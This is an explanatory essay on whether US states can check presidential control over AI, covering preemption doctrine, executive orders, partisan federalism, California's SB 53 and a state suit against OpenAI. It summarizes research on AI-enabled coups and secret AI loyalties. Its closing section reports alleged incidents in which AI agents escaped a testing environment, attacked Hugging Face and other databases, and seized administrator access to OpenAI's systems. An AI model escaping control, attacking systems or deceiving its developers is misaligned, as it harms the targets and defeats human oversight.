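# State governments as a check on presidential power over AI

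## What states control and what the president controls

The United States divides power between a national government and fifty states, each with its own constitution, legislature, courts and police. Under this division, called federalism, both levels of government hold power over artificial intelligence (AI). The president directs the federal agencies and the armed forces, which buy and use AI systems. States write much of the ordinary law that governs AI companies, including law on fraud, injury, land and electricity. A president who wanted control over AI would therefore need companies, records and sites that are also under state officials' authority. How much those officials could do to limit that control depends first on how the Constitution divides authority.

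### Enumerated powers and the police power

Congress may legislate only on subjects that the Constitution assigns to it. Article I lists most of them, including taxing and spending, raising armies, and regulating commerce among the states and with foreign nations. It also lets Congress pass laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out the rest. A state legislature needs no such list and can act on anything that affects the health, safety or welfare of its residents, unless its own constitution or federal law prevents it. This general authority, called the police power, is the basis for zoning, medical licensing, building codes and most criminal law.

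The federal government has no police power of its own. In 1870 the Supreme Court struck down a federal statute that punished the sale of dangerous lamp oils. The statute remained valid only in places where Congress has exclusive authority, such as the District of Columbia. According to Justia's *Federal Police Power*, the Court reasoned that Congress's power over commerce among the states did not extend to trade within a single state.

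That case is a poor guide to what Congress could do about AI today, because the Court has read the commerce power much more broadly since the late 1930s. A company that trains a model in one state and sells access to it in all fifty is engaged in interstate commerce on almost any reading, so Congress could write national rules for AI. It had not done so by December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states moving ahead without a comprehensive federal law.

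The Tenth Amendment, ratified in 1791, reserves to the states or to the people whatever powers the Constitution neither gives to the United States nor denies to the states. James Madison had already written in *The Federalist* that the states kept "a residuary and inviolable sovereignty", which the Heritage Foundation's *Reserved Powers of the States* treats as the principle behind the amendment. Courts have given the amendment less force than that language suggests. When Congress chartered a national bank, Maryland's lawyers argued that the power to create corporations belonged to the states. Chief Justice John Marshall rejected that argument in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) and instead read the "necessary and proper" clause expansively, as the official commentary Constitution Annotated (2002) explains. In 1941 the Court called the amendment "but a truism", a phrase quoted in FindLaw's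 *The Tenth Amendment*. The amendment's main modern use is the rule against commandeering, which bars the federal government from ordering state officials to carry out federal programs. Otherwise, a state that invokes the amendment still has to show that the federal government lacks the power it claims.

### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI, makes the Constitution, valid federal statutes and treaties the supreme law of the land and requires state judges to follow them over conflicting state law. Preemption is the displacement of state law by valid federal law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, sorts preemption by how Congress shows its intent.

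In express preemption, Congress states in a statute that it overrides state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", and the Supreme Court relied on that clause to stop a state from policing how airlines advertised their fares.

Field preemption applies even without such a clause, when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly, or the federal interest is so dominant, that courts infer an intent to leave the states no room. It displaces even state laws that agree with federal law. In 1941, the Court held that federal registration law displaced a Pennsylvania law requiring foreigners to register with the state and carry an identity card.

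Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both the state and federal laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. In the Court's example of impossibility, federal law forbids selling avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state forbids selling those with less than 8 percent, so no seller could comply with both.

The "obstacle" branch of conflict preemption is the contested one. Federal safety rules once let carmakers choose among airbags and other restraints, and the Supreme Court held that a negligence claim over a missing airbag was preempted because it would defeat that choice, even though the statute's express preemption clause did not cover the claim. Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch have urged the Court to abandon this kind of reasoning because it lets judges strike down state laws based on purposes that Congress never enacted. This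 was still a minority view when Adkins and colleagues wrote. Courts also sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to override the states' police powers, but the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently. These disputes matter more for AI than for airlines because there is no comprehensive AI statute with a general preemption clause. A challenger to a state AI law must therefore usually argue that preemption is implied or rely on some other part of the Constitution.

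Supporters of preemption make a serious policy case for national rules, citing the cost of complying with many regimes at once and the expertise of federal agencies. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, gave Keith's panel the example of laws that require websites to verify a user's age while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, answered that states are "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can copy. Both arguments are about what Congress should enact, and a president persuaded by Schruers would still need legal authority to act.

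### Why a president's order does not bind a state by itself

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to federal officials. No statute gives presidents a general power to issue one. An order has legal force only if it draws on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on authority that Congress has delegated (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*). An order telling an agency how to use its existing powers binds the agency, but it can change what a state must do only if some further law gives it that effect.

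In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court considered a president's attempt to direct state courts. The International Court of Justice had ruled in 2004 that the United States violated a treaty by failing to tell 51 Mexican nationals of their right to consular help, and that American courts must review their convictions. In February 2005 President George W. Bush issued a memorandum declaring that state courts would give effect to the ruling. José Medellín, whom a Texas court had sentenced to death for murder, asked the state's courts to reopen his case. They refused because state rules limited repeat petitions. The Supreme Court sided with Texas, holding that the president could not turn the treaty obligation into domestic law on his own, though it called his interest in honoring the treaty "plainly compelling."

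The Court used a test that Justice Robert Jackson had devised in 1952, when it stopped President Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. A president's power is at its height when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the president acts against Congress's will. Bush's memorandum fell into the last category. The Senate had ratified the treaties on the understanding that they would have no domestic effect without further legislation, so enforcing them by memorandum contradicted the terms of its consent. It also did not help Bush's case that federal lawyers had told the Court in 1998, when Paraguay tried to stop an execution in Virginia, that Washington could offer the state "only persuasion".

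*Medellin* leaves a president some room to override state law. The majority agreed with the dissenters that a president acting under a ratified treaty might sometimes be able to set aside state law, and it limited its decision to the case before it. It also left intact earlier rulings that let presidents settle certain claims against foreign governments by executive agreement. More important for AI, Congress can give the president discretion that displaces state law. Massachusetts once restricted state purchases from companies that did business with Burma. The Court held that a federal sanctions statute preempted the restriction, partly because Congress had given the president flexibility to add or lift sanctions and the state law interfered with that flexibility. Agency regulations can also preempt state law if a statute gives the agency the necessary authority.

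Any presidential action against a state therefore needs support from a statute or a power in Article II. Executive Order 14365, the December 2025 order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws, does not displace any of those laws by itself. The Justice Department has to sue and persuade a court to block each one, according to a commentary on Mondaq.

### The state offices, and how a case reaches the Supreme Court

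A state's legislature writes its statutes and controls its budget. The governor signs or vetoes bills, runs most state agencies, and commands the state's National Guard unless the president takes its units into federal service. The utility commission supervises electricity companies, including their rates and often the terms on which they serve very large customers such as data centers.

The attorney general is the state's chief lawyer and can bring cases against companies under state law or sue the federal government. In most states, voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so the two may belong to different parties. Party does not always determine which side an attorney general takes. In *Medellin*, Texas's Republican attorney general opposed a Republican president, and the attorneys general of 28 other states and Puerto Rico, including Democrats from California and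 Delaware, backed Texas.

President Donald Trump's opponents will hold more state offices in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts 30 Democratic governorships after the midterm elections, six of them newly won, and reports new Democratic attorneys general in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas.

A state that objects to a presidential directive usually sues the officials who carry it out. The Supreme Court has held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute for challenging federal agencies, does not apply directly to the president. Richards notes that courts can still review an agency's actions to implement an order and set those actions aside if they conflict with a statute.

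The case normally begins before a single judge in a federal district court. Because a full trial can take years, the state often asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps things as they are while the case continues. The state must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that fairness and the public interest favor the order. In an emergency, the judge can first issue a temporary restraining order, which normally lasts up to 14 days.

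If the judge grants the injunction, the federal government can appeal at once to a regional court of appeals, where three judges usually hear the case. It can also ask that court for a stay, which suspends the injunction during the appeal. If the appeals court refuses, the government can ask the Supreme Court for a stay through its emergency docket. The application goes to the justice responsible for that region, who usually refers important applications to all nine justices, five of whom must agree to grant a stay. The Court generally decides on written briefs alone and sometimes gives no reason. States use the same route when they lose in a lower court.

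An emergency order settles whose position governs until there is a final ruling on whether the president acted lawfully. *Medellin*, which came up through the Texas courts on the ordinary docket, ended three years after Bush signed his memorandum. A policy that stays in force that long may achieve its purpose before any court rules on it.

### What control means, and what a check can do

"Presidential control over AI" can describe three different things, and state powers do not bear on them equally.

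The president is directing his own subordinates when the federal government uses AI internally, for instance when an agency runs surveillance software over records to choose whom to investigate.

Another is directing the companies that build AI or supply its parts. A president has some legal means of doing this, such as contracts and export licenses, and can also apply informal pressure. In November 2026 Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to reinstate the chief executive who had just resigned. Lau and colleagues report that the board had said it did not intend to bring him back but changed its position within a week.

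The remaining kind is removing rules that others have made. Lawsuits and federal statutes can do that. A letter can also stop a rule before it exists, which leaves a court with little to strike down. A Utah bill sponsored by Fiefia would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, and it then died in the Senate.

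Checks also differ in whether they forbid an action, delay it, make it more expensive, or expose it to people who can respond. Nuclear power has examples of all four, even though federal law displaces state regulation of nuclear safety. Virginia bans uranium mining, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in 2019. California made new nuclear plants wait until a state agency found that there was an adequate means of disposing of their spent fuel, and the Court let that condition stand because the state's concern was economic. The Court also allowed punitive damages against a laboratory over a worker's plutonium contamination, which made carelessness more expensive. And it allowed an employee who had reported safety problems to sue under state law for retaliation, a protection that helps such reports reach outsiders. Adkins and colleagues trace these results partly to Congress, which had expressly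 left the states some authority over nuclear power.

In each of those cases the state acted on a company or other private party. A state may not regulate the federal government directly, so it often has to influence a president through the people and businesses he relies on. The table shows which state powers bear on which kind of control. "Indirectly" means the power acts on a business that supplies the government.

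| State power | Who uses it | Using AI inside the government | Directing AI companies | Removing rules made by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws on company safety, disclosure and liability | Legislature, attorney general | Indirectly | Yes | Yes, as the rules at stake |
| Suits against the federal government | Attorney general | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Withholding state officers and records | Governor, legislature | Yes | No | No |
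| Applying state law to federal officers | Legislature, prosecutors | Yes | No | No |
| Command of state police and the National Guard | Governor | Yes, in enforcement at home | No | No |
| Permits and terms for land, electricity and water | Utility commission, state and local agencies | Indirectly | Yes | No |

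## The argument that states can check a president, premise by premise

State powers over AI amount to a check on a president only if several further things are true. Scholars of federalism have mostly defended those things separately, and often with no thought of AI. Put together for this subject, the argument has five premises:

1. A president who seeks control over AI needs things that states hold, such as officers, records, sites, electricity and legal authority over companies.
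2. States may lawfully withhold those things or attach conditions to them.
3. Courts will enforce the states' rights in time to matter, and the federal executive will obey.
4. Enough states will be willing to act.
5. States will use the power to protect liberty.

The first four premises concern whether states could constrain a president, and the fifth concerns whether they should. Small doubts about the first four add up, because all of them have to hold. If each were 80 percent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four hold would be about 41 percent. They aren't independent (states sue more readily when they expect to win, for instance), so the figure only illustrates why the whole argument can be doubtful even if each step sounds plausible.

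### What a president needs from the states

The best-known support for the first premise comes from *Federalist 51*, one of the newspaper essays that urged New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution. Published in February 1788, it describes a "double security" for the people's rights. The people divide power between the state and federal governments, then divide each government into departments, so that the two governments control each other and each controls itself.

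*Federalist No. 46*, from the previous week, explains how the states would do their part. Madison imagined a federal measure that was unpopular in some state. Residents might refuse to cooperate with federal officers, the governor could show disapproval, and the legislature could create legal obstacles. He thought this would cause "very serious impediments" in a large state. If several neighboring states agreed, the federal government "would hardly be willing to encounter" the resulting obstacles.

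Madison also reckoned that no country could keep more than a hundredth of its population under arms, which limited the United States to an army of 25,000 or 30,000. That army would face a militia of nearly half a million, led by officers whom the state governments appointed. These numbers are long out of date, and a president can now take the National Guard, the militia's modern form, into federal service. But it is still true, as Madison's argument assumed, that a government needs many people to carry out its orders and that some of them answer to someone else.

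Modern scholars have looked for this dependence more in administration than in military force. States run many federal programs, and earlier writers tended to treat them either as rivals outside the federal system or as its loyal servants. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken, in *Uncooperative Federalism*, argued that a state's role as servant can itself give it the means to dissent. A state agency that administers a federal program knows how the program works and makes many of the daily decisions, and Washington can't easily replace the agency. Bulman-Pozen (2014), in *Partisan Federalism*, gives the example of states that administered federal immigration law "in a decidedly uncooperative manner".

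States have little of this leverage where AI companies are concerned. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so states have no large federal AI program that they could run badly. Gerken's argument applies better to a president who wants to use AI for domestic enforcement and needs the records and officers of programs that states already administer.

States also depend on the federal government. *Agonistic Federalism*, a Texas Law Review article on the federal-state conflicts of the second Trump administration, describes how federal officials used shared programs to pressure states, as when they cut off child nutrition money to Maine in a dispute over transgender athletes. A state that threatens to stop cooperating may have more to lose than the president does.

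### If AI replaces officials and soldiers

Madison's calculation and Gerken's account of dissent both assume that governing takes many people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar question that assumption in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They observe that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. A leader who could replace those people with AI systems loyal only to that leader would no longer need their consent. They think the danger is greatest in the military, where autonomous weapons and robots could replace soldiers. They also warn that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and that a few people could gain exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

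This objection weakens the first premise wherever it depends on labor. A state's refusal to lend its police analysts has force because the federal government must then pay to hire its own. If software can do the analysis, the government only has to pay to run the software. The objection also weakens the second half of the third premise. A court order restrains a president partly because officials hesitate to carry out a policy that a judge has declared unlawful, but an AI system built to obey one person might carry it out anyway.

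But a president who replaced analysts with software would still need records, some of which belong to states. He would also need more data centers and electricity than before, as well as the companies that build the systems, all of which are subject to state law. The objection does not undermine the second premise either, because a state's legal right to refuse does not depend on whether the federal government has an alternative. It also does not affect the states' willingness to act.

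*AI-enabled coups* is also about AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offense. A system that plans raids better than any human would still need officers to carry them out. AI would probably take over office work before patrols and arrests, so state police would keep some of their importance after state analysts had lost theirs. States that want to bargain with their cooperation may therefore have less to offer later than they do now.

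### What states may lawfully withhold

The strongest legal support for the second premise is the anti-commandeering rule, which lets states refuse to carry out federal programs. This right also gives states bargaining power, because they can ask for conditions before agreeing to cooperate.

A less obvious argument, about the president in particular, is that states can in effect hold the president to what Congress enacted. When Congress gives states a role in administering a statute, state officials sometimes disagree with the president about what it requires. Bulman-Pozen (2012), in *Federalism as a Safeguard of the Separation of Powers*, explains that a state can then argue that its reading fits Congress's purposes, and the executive has to answer in the same terms instead of simply stating what the president wants. The state can also turn to the courts or Congress for support. The Supreme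 Court's decision in *Medellin* likewise limited presidential power to what Congress enacted.

This check depends on a statute that gives states a role, and for AI there mostly isn't one. A state facing a presidential demand for a company's model would have to argue that Congress never gave the president that authority. That may be a good argument, but any company could make it, and the state would lack the special standing that comes from administering a federal program.

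Most state powers are also less secure than Madison expected. *States in the Separation of Powers* (Young 2025) traces a change in doctrine since the New Deal, the expansion of federal programs in the 1930s. The older doctrine protected states by keeping Congress within a limited list of subjects. The newer one treats states as participants in a system of checks and balances and gives them few such formal protections. Congress could therefore displace most state rules for AI companies, although it still could not order state officers to carry out a federal program. The second premise is much stronger when a president acts alone than when the president has a majority in Congress.

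States have some tools that courts have hardly tested. *Agonistic Federalism* suggests, for example, that a state could stop its agencies from buying from companies that help the federal government with surveillance. The model is Texas, whose comptroller in 2022 banned state and local governments from doing business with firms that "boycott" fossil fuels. Such a ban could matter to AI companies that want state contracts, but it would be open to legal challenge. States may not discriminate against federal contractors, and courts struck down Massachusetts's restriction on buying from companies that traded with Burma. The article doesn't endorse every tool it lists, and it predicts that courts would reject some of the more extreme ones, such as a state penalty for paying federal taxes.

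### Whether courts act in time and presidents obey

In 1954 the legal scholar Herbert Wechsler put forward an influential theory that states did not need the courts to protect them. He argued that national politics already did so, because states help choose senators, draw House districts and elect the president. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Flashback Friday*, the Supreme Court embraced this "political safeguards" theory in *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), but critics replied that the safeguards had eroded substantially by then.

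Even if Wechsler was right about Congress, his theory offers little protection against executive orders. A senator can block a bill that would harm her state, but an executive order doesn't have to pass the Senate. The Electoral College gives states a role in choosing the president but not in deciding which orders he signs. The scholar Larry Kramer later tried to repair the theory by arguing that federal politicians respect state governments because they need their party's allies in the states to win elections. That works only when a state's leaders belong to the president's party, which is when the state is least likely to resist him.

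So states need courts after all. Since *Garcia*, the Supreme Court has given states some protection, including the anti-commandeering rule. *Agonistic Federalism* found that lower federal courts routinely sided with the states in the first lawsuits against the second Trump administration's withdrawals of federal support. The article adds that the Supreme Court could still narrow the states' right to sue or their Tenth Amendment protections.

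Those early victories may not carry over to AI. An injunction can restart a grant payment and leave the state roughly where it was. Once an agency has copied a state database or obtained a company's model, a judge can order officials to delete it, but it's hard to verify that they have or to undo what they learned from it. Delay therefore harms a state more in a dispute over data or models than in one over grants.

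Whether a president will obey the courts is a separate problem, because judges command no troops and rely on the executive to carry out their orders. *Agonistic Federalism* notes growing doubts about whether the White House will comply with federal courts, and suggests that if both sides stopped respecting such limits, the result might no longer count as federalism. A president deciding whether to defy a court will consider how many governors, legislators and voters would turn against him, so the third premise depends partly on the fourth.

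### Why a state would oppose a president

Madison expected states to unite against federal encroachment. In *Federalist No. 46*, he wrote that it would be a signal of "general alarm" and that "every government would espouse the common cause." He assumed that state officials would defend their state's authority because that authority was their own.

Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes challenged the same assumption about the federal branches, that Congress will defend its powers against the president out of institutional ambition. In a 2006 article, as NYU Law Magazine's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned* reports, they argued that the real competition is between parties, which they called "separation of parties, not powers". On their account, Congress has little reason to restrain the president when his party controls it and a strong reason when the other party does.

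Bulman-Pozen extended the idea to the states in *Partisan Federalism*. She observes that states oppose Washington when the other party is in charge there, not because of anything inherent in state government. Republican officials in 27 states sued over President Barack Obama's health care law in 2010, arguing that it intruded on state sovereignty, and no Democratic state official joined them. A few years earlier, Democratic officials in eight states passed laws to support embryonic stem cell research after a Republican president barred federal money for it.

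This undermines Madison's version of the fourth premise and supplies a better one. States will almost never all resist together, but with fifty states, the party out of power nationally always governs some of them, and its officials have their own ambitions and voters to satisfy. When Bulman-Pozen wrote, Republicans held the governorship and legislature in 23 states and Democrats in 13. State opposition may therefore matter most when one party controls the whole federal government and Congress has stopped restraining the president. The States Forum's *Firebreak Federalism* describes the states in that situation as a potentially more meaningful safeguard than competition among the branches.

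*Agonistic Federalism* points out that the coalitions of states suing the administration in 2025 included Democratic-led states but no Republican-led ones. It also identifies a free-rider problem. If the plaintiffs win an order that restores federal money everywhere, Republican-led states get the money without having to criticize the president.

Partisanship is only part of the explanation, as Bulman-Pozen herself says and as Texas's part in *Medellin* showed. But Utah's AI safety bill died after the White House objected, which suggests that a state whose leaders share the president's party may often give way even when some of its legislators want to resist.

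The number of states needed to check a president depends on how they do it. A state that refuses to lend its police protects mainly its own residents, and a president could still get help in the rest of the country. But a single state that is home to several leading AI developers could pass a law that affects products sold everywhere. One state with a good case can also challenge a presidential order in court, though the remedy might cover only that state.

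### Whether states would protect liberty

Madison admitted that states might sometimes resist when they were wrong, because even a "warrantable measure" could be unpopular and meet the same obstruction. He also wrote that state legislators often sacrificed their state's lasting interest to the particular views of their own counties, and he expected them to care even less about the Union.

The partisan explanation makes this worse. If state officials oppose a president because of his party, they may fight lawful policies they dislike and ignore abuses by a president they support. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Blue States and Federalism*, the critic Ray Nothstine makes the first of these complaints about Democratic-led states and considers their preparations to resist Trump mere partisan maneuvering. Bulman-Pozen is sympathetic to partisan federalism but concedes that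 a reader could accept her description of it and still find it "pernicious".

States can threaten liberty as well as protect it. In the 1850s, some northern states resisted federal efforts to return people who had escaped slavery, while South Carolina asserted a right to secede. Today a governor could use AI surveillance against residents as readily as a president could. *Agonistic Federalism* cites the political scientist Jacob Grumbach, who argues that anti-democratic tactics can develop in states and later spread.

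The fifth premise is easier to defend if it does not require good motives. An attorney general who sues a president to win votes may still stop him from doing something illegal, because the judge decides the case on the law. Motive does affect which cases attorneys general bring, so this protection would come and go with elections and would be weakest for people in states that the president's party controls. *State Public-Law Litigation*, which takes a generally favorable view of suits by states, warns that attorneys general risk a backlash from courts and other officials if their cases appear to be bitter partisan fights.

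### The case for a single national decision-maker

Opponents of state power over AI can cite the same *Federalist* essays as its supporters. Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, the national government depended on the states to carry out its decisions, and the framers of the Constitution wanted a government that could act on citizens directly. As the University of Louisville's *On the Defects in the Articles of Confederation* explains, *Federalist 17* treated state encroachment on national power as the real danger and found little in the new government to tempt a tyrant. On this view, a president's dependence on state cooperation is a leftover weakness that the country should not deepen.

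That view is strongest on national security. AI systems can have military uses, and the Constitution makes the president commander in chief. Governors have no foreign intelligence services and usually can't see the classified information that might justify an urgent demand on an AI company. If one state's rules or permits delayed a system that the armed forces needed, people in all fifty states would bear the risk. Foreign governments also need to know that an AI agreement with the federal government will hold in the states where the companies operate.

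The economic argument starts from the fact that a company trains a model once and sells it across the country. If building a separate version for each state costs too much, the company may follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. If two states make conflicting demands, it may be unable to sell the same product in both. Fifty sets of rules also favor the largest companies, which can best afford the lawyers.

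Another problem is minority rule. About one American in nine lives in California. If its legislature sets conditions that every major developer follows, the rest of the country lives under rules made by people it did not elect and cannot remove. John C. Calhoun, the South Carolina politician who defended a state's power to nullify federal law in the 1830s, wanted this kind of power. *Agonistic Federalism* quotes a historical account in which Calhoun first decided that a minority should have a veto and then found a reading of the Constitution to support it. The article also warns that retaliation between states and the federal government could escalate until it endangers the Union. It cites a 2021 poll in which 52 percent of Trump voters and 41 percent of Biden voters at least somewhat favored states seceding.

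The minority-rule objection fits some state powers much better than others. Calhoun claimed that a state could cancel a federal law within its borders. A state that refuses to lend its police leaves the law in force and federal officers free to enforce it. A state that regulates a company selling nationwide comes closer to governing people in other states, so the objection is stronger there. But national institutions can also give power to a minority. *Agonistic Federalism* cites Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt's finding that Republican senators have never represented a majority of the population this century. That reply applies less well to Trump himself, who won more votes than his opponent in 2024.

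The economic and majority-rule arguments both support having Congress preempt state AI laws by statute, after a vote by members from every state. When Congress has declined to do so, a president who removes those laws on his own can't claim he is only carrying out the majority's decision.

Security emergencies are a harder case, because they may leave no time for Congress to vote. Congress can prepare by giving the president defined powers in advance, and a state that obstructed their lawful use would have a weak case. If the president went beyond those powers, he would be asking states and judges to trust his account of a danger they cannot examine. Truman asked for similar trust in the steel seizure case, and the Supreme Court ruled against him.

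## State power over AI companies, above all in California

A president who wants a company's AI model must get it from a business that also has to obey state law. California matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic and several of their largest competitors are based there. Its legislature has passed a safety law for developers of the most capable models, and its attorney general is suing OpenAI over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction). Neither the law nor the suit was aimed at a president, but they affect presidential power if they change what a company can give the government or who finds out about it.

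### Why California can bind the leading laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. Courts in a company's home state can hear almost any claim against it, including claims about events elsewhere. So can courts in the state where it is incorporated, which for many large American businesses is Delaware. Courts in any other state can usually hear only claims connected to what the company did in that state.

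A laboratory in California must also follow the state's labor law. The state can stop it from firing an engineer who reports a danger, and can void contract terms that would keep her quiet.

Charity law also gives California power over OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit. State attorneys general supervise nonprofits to ensure they use their assets for the purposes they promised. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* reports that when OpenAI planned to reorganize in 2025, Attorneys General Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware told its board that the plan was subject to review because OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California.

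Every state has some authority over AI companies that sell to its residents. A company that offers a chatbot to people in Florida has to obey Florida's consumer law wherever its engineers work. This basis for state authority is the hardest for a company to escape, because it would have to give up its customers in that state.

### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a heavily lobbied AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. On 29 September 2025 he signed a narrower one, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). MultiState (2025) notes that it regulates the companies that develop the models, unlike laws for businesses that use AI tools.

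*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the act's text as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The act places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Neither definition depends on where the company is based.

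Most of the act concerns "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
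- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks, uses outside evaluators, and protects unreleased models from theft. But SB 53 sets no safety standard of its own, and a company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a president persuaded a laboratory to drop a safeguard, Californians might learn about the change, but the act wouldn't prevent it.

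By the time it releases a new model, every frontier developer must also publish a report describing the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. Normally every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This last duty could matter a good deal, because a laboratory may use its most capable model for months before releasing it to the public.

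Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but state officials may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government.

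The whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. An employee who sues needs to show only that her report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court order to stop retaliating stays in force during an appeal. The provisions don't mention going to the press.

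Only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A California Assembly analysis lists amendments that lowered this maximum from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. Anthropic supported the bill.

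### What SB 53 leaves to the federal government

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government," so a properly authorized military cyber operation would fall outside the act. The wording does not exclude illegal federal operations, so a state could argue that the developer still had to assess and report the danger from one. But someone would first have to establish that the operation was illegal. A company with a 15-day deadline would probably accept a federal agency's assurance that it was lawful, especially if the details were classified.

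Many of the ways people fear a president might use AI would fall outside the act even without this exclusion. Suppose an agency uses a model to search tax and vehicle records and choose whom to investigate. The model isn't helping to build a weapon, committing a crime on its own or escaping anyone's control. This use could seriously damage political freedom without injuring anybody or destroying property.

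A provision near the end of SB 53 weakens the act further by exempting frontier developers wherever it "strictly conflicts" with a contract they have signed with a federal body. A federal agency could thus, without a vote in Congress, write a contract that forbids a developer to tell state officials about a project, and the developer could cite that clause as a reason not to report. The word "strictly" limits the exemption, because most contrac​ts would still allow a company to publish a general framework. The company also has to agree to the contract, so the exemption helps a president most when the company is already willing to work with him.

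AGORA's text also lets federal standards replace California's rules on incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. Developers may then follow the federal standard instead. That standard need not require them to report anything to California, so the state could end up relying on the federal government to learn of an incident, which would make it easier for a president to keep the incident quiet.

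The same provision could also work against a president. A developer that opts for the federal standard and then breaks it has violated California law, and Bonta could sue even if federal officials ignored the breach. If the federal standard later became weaker than California's, the state office would have to withdraw its designation. Whether the provision reduces or increases state power would depend largely on how closely that office monitors the federal standard.

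### The suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Bonta sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. It was the first state suit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

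California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days. OpenAI had left safeguards off the models for testing, and it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta claims that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. He also describes similar attacks, discovered later, on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information. In another incident, agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

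Bonta also says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that this figure comes from the company and does not mean 80 successful cyberattacks. The disclosure is an example of what a state investigation can bring out, but the investigation also showed the limits of a subpoena, a legal demand for information. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and would not describe all the incidents it knew about.

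Bonta's suit claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about how safely it tested its models and by letting agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. He also calls the testing a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people, arguing that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

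Neither claim relies on SB 53 itself, and the act's definitions may explain why. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which nobody has alleged here. A model that deceives its developer can trigger the reporting duty without hurting anyone, but only if its conduct shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Bonta might have been able to argue that it did. The older laws were easier to use because neither requires 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

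Bonta wants a court order requiring OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants the company to return money it acquired through unfair practices, give up profits from them, and pay civil penalties.

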